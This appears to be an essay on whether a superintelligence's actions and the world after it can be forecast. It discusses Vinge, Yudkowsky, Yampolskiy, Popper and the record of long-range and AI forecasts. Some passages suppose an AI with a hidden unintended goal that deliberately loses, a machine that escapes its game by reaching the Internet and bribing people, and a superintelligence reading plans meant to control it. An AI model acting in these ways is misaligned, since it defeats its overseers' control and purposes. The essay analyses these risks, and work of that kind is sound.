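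The 99% figure comes from ratings, which chess organizations calculate from the results of many past games played under the same conditions. It doesn't require understanding the champion's plans. The formula also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces, so the rating gap no longer gives the right odds if the stronger player begins without a queen. Nobody has a rating for a superintelligence's contests with the rest of the world, or knows what resources it would start with.

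### Away from the chessboard

If Anyone Builds It extends the lesson from the chess program Stockfish to machines that act in the real world. It argues that as these machines get smarter, their exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This prediction is useful in chess because the goal is known, the rules are fixed and nothing outside the board affects the game. Forecasts about a superintelligence might have none of these advantages.

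Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code, so everyone knew it would try to win. Developers of today's large AI models adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training, and they can't simply inspect those numbers to find a goal. If we don't know a machine's goal, we learn almost nothing from a forecast that the machine will achieve it.

Suppose a spectator thinks there is an even chance that a chess program has a goal its makers never intended and is trying to get itself checkmated. If the program is rated 800 points above its opponent, its expected score falls from 0.99 to about 0.50. Making the program stronger doesn't make the result easier to predict, because it also gets better at losing on purpose. Greater skill makes the program more certain to achieve its goal, but doesn't help the spectator work out what that goal is.

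The laws of nature are fixed, but people do not know all of them and have not worked out everything that follows from the ones they know. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person might understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but would not recognize the sketch as a good solution because they would lack the physics needed to see why it works. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly cognitively uncontainable if it can win with options that people did not imagine, could not invent and would not understand if they glimpsed them in advance.

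How much a more capable mind could surprise us depends on how well we understand the domain. Chemistry is well understood, and even a very clever machine should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood. Confidence tricks and propaganda have often worked in ways that surprised people, so a planner has more reason to expect surprises there.

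The closed-board condition fails most obviously. A novice who plays a modern chess program can't imagine everything it might do with its pieces, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. The program is uncontainable in chess but easy to contain in the wider world. Simple games may be fully containable, because anyone who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the machine can't turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the Internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Every game takes place inside the real world, so an agent capable enough to notice this has options beyond the moves in the rules.

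A forecaster needs a list of possible actions before assigning them probabilities. Giving each of the 20 possible first moves in chess a 5% probability is crude, but it covers every option. In the real world, the forecaster must also assign a probability to "something I haven't thought of", and Vinge's reasoning suggests that a more capable agent will often choose an action in that category.

Some participants in the debates of the 1990s concluded that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, unless physics ruled it out. In *Re: The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) replied to one of them that the man probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. Hanson's point was that one person's failure to find a method doesn't prove that none exists. The man answered that he could look up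 the black hole's temperature or ask an expert. Nobody can yet look up the choices of a superintelligence, which weakens the comparison and leaves planners without a better method until someone finds one.

An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. Yudkowsky notes that a program might surprise its makers while being less competent than they are overall, because it searches possibilities that humans handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things fit this description. If so, this kind of unpredictability does not require a singularity and arrives gradually, in some fields well before others.

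### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved that superintelligent AI is unpredictable. As Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines it, unpredictability is the inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even for someone who knows its final goals. His proof takes a few lines:

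1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could make the same decisions.
3. The person would then be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This is Vinge's principle applied beyond chess, where the argument is weaker. It infers that a person who can predict the machine's decisions must be as smart as the machine, which assumes that the person works the decisions out unaided. Someone who predicts them by running a copy, or because the machine announces its plans and keeps to them, has not become smarter. The inference also requires the person to predict all the decisions, or at least all the difficult ones. Anyone might correctly predict that a superintelligent chess player will recapture when its queen is taken, without being as smart as the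 player.

The conclusion is also modest, because it rules out only precise, consistent prediction of every action. Nobody can predict a cat that well, although people are smarter than cats. Almost no living thing is that predictable, yet people can usually plan without such predictions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical methods can do better than chance, and says his result only limits how well they can work. But the proof doesn't show how tight this limit is, which a planner would want to know.

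He does suggest measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing an event. As a rule of thumb, he treats this surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the agent. This seems roughly right for the moves in a chess game, but it is backwards for the result, which becomes less surprising as the gap widens.

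Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means completely safe AI will never be possible, though people can still aim for safer AI. The proof alone does not support this conclusion. If a chess program checks each move against the rules before making it, an engineer can be certain that it will never move a rook diagonally, even without being able to predict any of its moves. Many programs rely on guarantees of this kind.

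Arbital draws a similar lesson for an agent that designs its own successor. The designer must approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will sense, think or do, and so can reason about those things only through general statements, such as "whatever action the successor takes, it will first have checked that action against this test". The test is hard to write for the open world because a rule like "no action leads to disaster", unlike "a rook never moves diagonally", can't be checked without the sort of foresight the designer lacks.

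### Theorems about all programs

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. A behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem rules out a universal test, but particular programs can still be predictable. Anyone can see what a one-line program that prints "hello" will do, and researchers have proved that certain compilers and operating-system kernels meet exact specifications. The theorem also has nothing to do with intelligence. It applies even to collections of very stupid programs, and a superintelligence could not build the universal test either. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to be able to check every possible AI system for safety, but not a reason to expect prediction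 to become harder as machines become smarter.

Yampolskiy quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who infer from such results that people can't verify that a program will always behave well without running it and watching. This is misleading for particular programs, which people can sometimes prove correct without running them. Watching is also a weak substitute for proof, because a program that has behaved well for a week may do something new later.

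For some systems, the only way to find their exact future state is to run them step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy cites, found that some irreducible systems become predictable when viewed less closely. They studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour while ignoring small details. Human survival is also a large-scale outcome, but nobody has shown that a world with superintelligence can be simplified in the same way, and a detail as small as one error in a machine's goal might decide whether humans survive.

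### The goldfish and the butterfly

In a more vivid comparison than chess, Vinge said people would understand a superhuman mind about as well as a goldfish understands people. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) gathered responses to Vinge's ideas. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week public discussion followed on a mailing list.

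In his own comment, Hanson rejected the goldfish analogy. He denied that minds form a ladder on which each creature baffles those below it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything. Humans have general language and sciences of mind and computation, so they can think about kinds of minds that do not exist yet. Hanson allowed that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them, or at least learn them from someone else. He also pointed out that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member.

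In his reply, Vinge described a kind of superhuman that would fit Hanson's view. A person's conscious self is probably a small part of their mind and depends on a great deal of unconscious processing. A superhuman might have a conscious part no deeper than a human's, supported by a far larger unconscious system that combined vast amounts of information. To an observer, the superhuman would seem much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

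In *Singularity*, Hanson conceded in turn that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to the mild form of the claim.

Hanson's reply is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible, but understanding a kind of mind does not make its choices predictable. Deep Blue's programmers understood it better than almost anyone understands another person, because they had designed the search that chose its moves. They still could not predict its next move. Similarly, good poker players understand bluffing thoroughly but still lose money to bluffs.

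Hal Finney, a software developer, suggested in the discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) that humans might predict simple things about superhuman minds without grasping most of their thoughts. He argued that even insects predict people to some extent. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it instinctively treats any large animal as a possible threat, and some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have equally crude models of people, yet thrive around them.

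This clever reversal of the goldfish comparison is less comforting than it sounds. Lice and cockroaches have survived, but the Xerces blue, a butterfly of San Francisco's sand dunes, died out in the 1940s as the city spread over its habitat. Fleeing from large animals did not protect it from construction. The insects that thrive also owe their instincts to natural selection, in which countless variations arose across countless individuals and the ones that worked persisted. A planner who gets a superintelligence wrong might not have a next generation in which to improve the model.

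Hanson's reply does support conditional prediction. People who understand how a type of mind chooses its actions can predict what it will tend to do with a given goal and given information. Deep Blue's makers could predict that it would defend its king, and would have been right in most games. Such predictions help a planner only to the extent that someone can identify which type of mind the machine has.

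### What Popper leaves open

The philosopher Richard McDonough illustrates Popper's argument with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who expected population growth to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus used the knowledge of his time, and his prediction failed. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population.

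McDonough argues that Marx helped to defeat his own forecast by publishing it, because his theory of how capitalism would collapse gave capitalists new knowledge that they could use to change their practices. McDonough is more confident of this history than his evidence allows, but the mechanism is real. Survival planners face the same problem, since a superintelligence could read any published plan for controlling it.

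Popper explicitly allowed some social predictions. An economist can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Popper ruled out predicting historical events only to the extent that new knowledge might influence them. If machines are about to produce new knowledge very fast, that rules out a great many forecasts, but several kinds remain possible.

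People can sometimes predict a discovery without knowing its details. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it. Similarly, a forecaster today might predict that a cure for some disease will exist within twenty years without being able to describe it. Popper's argument doesn't rule out such a prediction. It applies only to predictions that state the discovery in full, because anyone who could make one would already have made the discovery.

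Mises Wire also finds a logical flaw in Popper's argument. If future knowledge is defined as what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it now, but this doesn't establish that there will be any or that it will matter. Similarly, a professor who tells students that they can't know the answers to questions they can't answer hasn't shown that the exam contains such questions. The article still expects unknown discoveries to shape history, as they always have. That is probably right, but it makes Popper's second step a generalization from experience, and experience might show that some kinds of discovery are much easier to foresee than others.

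Forecasting the speed of progress does not require knowing what will be discovered either. For decades, engineers predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and they were roughly right without knowing the designs that would make it happen. Similarly, the growth models of AI research estimate how fast software might improve, but not which algorithms would improve it.

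Predicting the rate of discovery leaves out much of what a survival plan needs. Someone who knew for certain that biological research would run ten times faster in the 2030s still wouldn't know whether a cheap vaccine or a cheap weapon would come first, and the two require different preparations. Faster discovery also reduces how many years ahead a forecaster can see. If a forecaster can foresee roughly ten years of research at today's pace, and machines begin to do that much research every year, the same forecaster can see only about one year ahead.

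In either case, Popper's argument doesn't quantify how far ahead anyone can forecast. Estimating that requires a record of how well people have predicted the rate and direction of technical change.

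## How well long-range and AI forecasts have done

A forecaster's prediction horizon is how far ahead they can predict better than a simple baseline, such as "nothing will change". Measuring it requires collecting forecasts with clear probabilities, waiting years for the outcomes, and comparing the forecasts' accuracy with the baseline's. Researchers have often done this for forecasts of a year or two, but rarely for forecasts more than five years ahead.

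### The Brier score

Most of these studies measure error with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

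Beating 0.25 is easy when events are rare. If 12% of the events on a list happen, a person who gives every one of them a 0% chance scores 0.12 without knowing anything about the subject. A forecaster's score therefore means little unless we compare it with the score from a simple rule like this on the same questions.

### Experts on politics, from one year to twenty-five

The best-known study of expert forecasters is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which took almost 20 years. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions for it (Gardner and Tetlock, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, 2011). For each question, an expert rated three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, on a scale from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

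Tetlock found that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Experts' style of thinking mattered more than their politics, qualifications or access to secrets. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, did worse than random guessing, while "foxes", who drew on many sources and often said "however", did somewhat better. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that more famous experts tended to be slightly less accurate. It also lists two rules based on recent frequencies that scored no better than the hedgehogs, so whether experts "lose to a simple rule" depends partly on which rule the researcher picks.

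Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the economist Bryan Caplan thinks the test was unfairly hard on the experts. The random guesser (Tetlock's "dart-throwing chimp") chose from a list of three sensible outcomes, which someone who understood politics had to write. Forecasters don't have such a list for a superintelligence's actions.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists of judgment, read too much into the study when they inferred that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. This is a good argument for the importance of accidents, but the main study covered only one to five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World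 Politics* that it had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond that.

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation, how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and added 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. The last forecasts came due in 2022. The table gives the average Brier scores.

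| Subject | Years ahead | Base-rate rule | "No change" rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

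The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, the share of listed cases in which the event happened. This is a demanding baseline because nobody could have known that share in advance.

Proliferation experts clearly beat the base rate at 10 and 25 years, and also beat the non-experts. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others. On border changes, both groups beat the base rate, but the specialists did no better than the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that this is because the engineering behind a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind a secession.

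These results disprove the claim that nobody can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but they don't support much more. Only three countries on the list changed their nuclear status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, using a scale so coarse that 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and they attributed the forecasters' success to easy questions in a placid period of history.

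They extrapolated the error curves and found that forecasts about borders would become no better than a coin flip shortly after 50 years. A coin flip is a weak baseline for rare events, though. The forecasters' lead over the base rate on borders had already shrunk from 0.04 at ten years to 0.02 at twenty-five, so that lead could disappear much sooner than 50 years.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years. The proliferation experts put it at 5% and the others at 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had been used, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better). In any period without a disaster, the forecasters who give it the lowest probability score best, whether or not they have the odds right. History runs only once, so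 nobody can tell whether the risk was tiny or the world happened to survive a serious one.

### Old predictions about technology

Long-range predictions about technology are more common, but most are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* identifies two problems, vague wording and outcomes that nobody can check. Some long-range forecasts are clear enough to score. One from 1980 put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and few of the interesting predictions about machines included a number and a date.

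Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people had done at predictions roughly like today's forecasts about AI. He needed people who weren't famous for having been right, so he chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century and used only their nonfiction. He commissioned the firm Arb Research, which collected about a third of that nonfiction, in 475 files of essays, books and interviews, and scored the predictions. The table gives the results from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead, leaving out the ambiguous ones.

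| Writer | All predictions correct | Difficult ones correct | Difficult, technical and dated ones correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 of 52 | 10 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 of 277 | 14 of 24 | 6 of 11 |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 of 60 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 1 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He concludes that casual guesses by professional entertainers were accurate enough that careful forecasts about AI deserve serious attention.

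The last column is the most informative, but it contains only 18 predictions by three men. Most of the other predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. None had a probability, and there was no baseline. Getting 44% of a list right could be remarkable or poor, depending on how bold or obvious the predictions were. Karnofsky makes this point too, and asks readers to look through the lists and judge for themselves.

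A few months later, the software engineer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He scored Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others had been too vague to score.

Kurzweil's case shows that a hit rate is a weak measure of accuracy, because it depends heavily on who does the scoring. Kurzweil claims 86% of his predictions were right, and Luu's figure of 7% comes from a list that an admirer had cited in support of that claim. A separate project that Karnofsky cites found about as many hits as misses among Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009. Among his predictions for 2019, misses outnumbered hits by almost three to one.

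Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly about whom to study, since Luu examined professional futurists and Karnofsky examined novelists. Luu's explanation of the failures is more useful than his percentages. He found that the poor forecasters applied a few favorite ideas to every subject and never reviewed their mistakes. For example, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. He thought it was already rising by almost half a year per year, but Luu finds the gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The better forecasters knew their field in depth, though Luu picked them from memory and admits that this may have biased the comparison. His conclusion still resembles Tetlock's about hedgehogs, despite very different data.

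*Futurism's Track Record* suggests, based on an impression rather than a systematic survey, that futurists have been fairly accurate about what would become technically possible. They were often too optimistic about when, and showed little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences. If this is right, it weakens the case for survival roadmaps, which depend heavily on timing and social consequences.

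### Predictions about AI

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is one of many. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such predictions. Over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', which many people took as proof that experts had no special insight.

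That second finding came from a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used described how each person had arrived at the prediction, and both men agreed that they had misread it. The paper is now mainly useful as history, because it shows that people had been confidently naming dates for decades but can't show whether experts had any advantage.

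A better test began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people spent June to October forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

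The AI questions produced the biggest surprises. Three of them concerned MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

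| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scored about 0.95 on the Brier scale, and the experts' 8.6% scored about 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. The four failures are related, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four.

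But the participants expected green technology to improve much faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured a small fraction of what either group had predicted. Because the forecasters misjudged the speed of change in both directions, a planner can't correct for the error by assuming that everything will come sooner.

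Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. Individually, members of both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues", partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The organizers had also hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust, but they found no relationship between accuracy on the early questions and views about the risk of extinction. An essay on the tournament, *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, suggests that the tournament's long-range forecasts are closer to opinion polls.

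*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the other direction by predicting progress that was too fast. In it, superintelligence arrives within about three years. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025. By their rough estimate, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on track. At that pace, events that the scenario places two years ahead would take about three. This is quite a good result for such a specific scenario, but they graded their own work, and they could not yet grade the later parts, which matter most to survival.

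Current forecasts still differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the institute behind the 2022 tournament, reports median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters. Its definition is demanding: machines must outdo 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. In July 2026, Metaculus, a site where anyone can post forecasts, listed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version.

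Definitions explain some of this gap, but people also disagree when the question is identical. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AGI a 9% chance of existing by 2030 and superforecasters gave it 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who worked together to estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

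This disagreement shows that the evidence the two groups share isn't strong enough to bring them to agree, though one group might still be right. Outsiders don't yet have a track record to help them decide which group to believe. Scoring the forecasts won't settle the larger question either, because there may be nobody left to score them if a catastrophe happens by 2100. If none happens, a 20% forecast scores 0.04 and a 0.12% forecast scores almost zero, which is a small difference from a single event.

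Planners often use forecasts even when they are unreliable. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and told his superiors. Gardner and Tetlock recount that he was told the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

### What faster change does to the range

The ranges so far are in calendar years, which may be the wrong unit if machines speed up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a century of technical progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban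 missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

In real history, a forecaster in January 1925 who could see ten years ahead at the ordinary pace would see as far as January 1935, almost four years before the discovery of fission. In the compressed version, ten years of events happen in one, so the same forecaster would see only as far as January 1926. Fission would be discovered about five months later, and the bomb would be ready by the following winter.

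If forecast accuracy falls with the amount of change, faster change shortens the range of forecasts proportionally. If change came ten times faster, the proliferation experts' range would fall from 25 years to two and a half.

The pace would probably rise gradually instead of jumping. If it starts at today's level and doubles every year, the amount of change after t years, counted in ordinary years, is

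(2^t − 1) / ln 2

This reaches 10 when t is almost exactly 3. A forecaster with a ten-year range would reach the end of it in about three years, even though the pace on the first day was normal.

Nobody has measured whether forecasting accuracy falls with the amount of change rather than with elapsed time. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the frequency of events is volatile, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test. There are at least two good reasons to think the simple division is wrong.

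Some surprises, such as earthquakes and prime ministers' heart attacks, don't become more common when research speeds up. Suppose half of a forecaster's error normally comes from events like these and half from technical change, and that the errors add up. If technology then advances ten times as fast, error accumulates 5.5 times as fast, and a ten-year forecasting range shrinks to about 1.8 years. It would shrink to one year if all the error came from technical change.

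The other reason points the opposite way. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. They compare it to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Slow human reactions help make the world predictable. When a bank fails, regulators step in, and when two countries quarrel, diplomats usually have weeks to calm things down. If shocks arrived ten times as fast and repairs took as long as ever, each shock would hit before people had dealt with the last one. The range could then shrink by more than a factor of ten. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

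The one-year figure is a reasonable first guess, but it could easily be too short or too long. It assumes that the forecaster does not improve, although the machines that speed up research might help with forecasting too.

### Machine forecasters and the pinball table

At least among humans, better thinking can extend how far ahead forecasts stay accurate. In a large forecasting tournament of the 2010s, superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were as accurate as other participants were at 100 days. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence had argued that errors pile up so quickly in any forecast that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Replying to him in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but takes the tournament result as a sign that ordinary human judgment is well short of them.

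Language models have been catching up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the institute that held the 2022 tournament, gives people and language models the same questions. In October 2025 the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.081 and the best model's was 0.101. Extending the trend, the institute expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models released since then may already have closed the gap. But the questions in these comparisons mostly resolve within weeks or months, so even clearly better scores would not show that models can forecast decades ahead.

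Forecasters get better when they receive quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and they are among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied. A person who makes 25-year forecasts might get one round of feedback in a career. AI models might get feedback much sooner. A model trained only on text written before 1997 could answer thousands of questions about the years up to 2022, and researchers could score its answers the same afternoon. The difficulty is keeping later text out of the training data.

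If machines tripled the range of forecasts, as superforecasters do compared with ordinary participants, they would offset part of the acceleration. Ten years of foresight would become thirty, and a tenfold speed-up would cut that to three years. Whoever is making the decisions would still have less warning than people have today.

For some systems, no amount of intelligence extends the range by much. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each time the ball hits a disk, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, because a slightly different point of contact on a curved surface sends the ball off at a noticeably different angle. After n bounces, an initial error e has become

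e × 5^n

If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, it grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in 12 bounces. An initial error the width of an atom, roughly a ten-billionth of a meter, therefore becomes about 2.4 centimeters, as large as the disks, and nobody can predict which disk the ball will hit next. Since nobody can measure a ball's position more finely than an atom, 12 bounces is the limit for a superintelligence too.

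The formula also gives the precision needed to predict each extra bounce. A forecaster who measures the ball's position to within 1.5 micrometers, about a hundredth of the thickness of a sheet of paper, can predict roughly six bounces. Predicting twelve requires a measurement more than 15,000 times as precise. Lawrence had this in mind, and he is right about systems like this one. Sotala is also right, because a person watching the ball by eye would be lucky to predict two or three bounces, and a machine could do several times better before it reached the limit.

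Small events sometimes have large political effects that are hard to predict. The Arab uprisings of 2011 began with the suicidal protest of a Tunisian fruit seller. Intelligence analysts had known for years that the region was unstable, but they could not have predicted who would set off the uprisings or on what day. Other outcomes are more stable because something counteracts disruptions. The list of countries likely to build a nuclear bomb barely changed for decades, because powerful states watched those countries and made it difficult for them to build one. Nobody has worked out how much of the world's future is stable in this way and how much depends on small, unpredictable events.

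### The forecasts nobody has scored

Every forecast in this record, including those about AI, concerns a world in which humans made the important decisions. Tetlock's experts predicted what governments would do, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted test scores and the price of hydrogen. No one has scored a forecast about a world after superintelligence, because there hasn't been one. To apply the record to such a world, a planner has to assume that errors will grow there roughly as they have here. That assumption is itself a long-range forecast of a kind that has never been tested, and so is the claim that prediction will fail completely after a singularity.

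## What may still be predicted after superintelligence

People trust astronomers' predictions of eclipses centuries from now, which nobody can check yet, because the laws of motion will almost certainly still hold. A forecaster who has never seen a superintelligence could likewise predict some of what follows its arrival if some regularity of today's world outlasts it. People have looked for such regularities in physics, in how agents pursue goals, in economic competition and in the lasting effects of early decisions.

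### A wall or a fog

Vinge pictured the limit of prediction as an opaque wall, which would leave planners unable to foresee anything beyond it. In his 1998 comment, Hanson wrote that he saw no sharp horizon, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities", as it always has. If Hanson is right, planners can still predict some broad features of the future after superintelligence, and can predict more as it gets closer.

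Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, and that many of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried to analyse the world after a singularity. He quoted a warning by the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg that the word ends inquiry much as "It is the Will of God" does among believers. Sandberg worried most about the idea that people will change into something completely different and unknowable, which he thought made people feel helpless. His warning is about the belief's effects, so it doesn't show that the belief is false. But Vinge had no decisive argument for the strong form of his claim, and an intuition is not a good enough reason to give up on analysis.

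Hanson ended by asking Vinge to rebuke the fans, which Vinge didn't quite do. He replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans despite his intuition, and that in a soft takeoff "it is a matter of life and death that we do so". In a later post, *Singularity*, he listed three cases for planning purposes: no recognizable singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft one. He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood and put a very hard takeoff first, rather than the soft takeoff in which he thought speculation could save lives.

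Vinge also used his scenarios to find warning signs. In one, progress stalls because large software systems become unmanageable, however fast the hardware gets. He suggested watching how people build their most powerful systems. He would bet on the stall if they kept to conventional software engineering, but expect the singularity if they turned to less deterministic methods borrowed from biology. In the latter case, he thought people might describe the best systems in biological terms within ten or fifteen years. Fourteen years later, artificial neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, began to win the main image-recognition contest. This was an unusually good forecast, but it concerned developments leading up to the singularity, not what would follow it.

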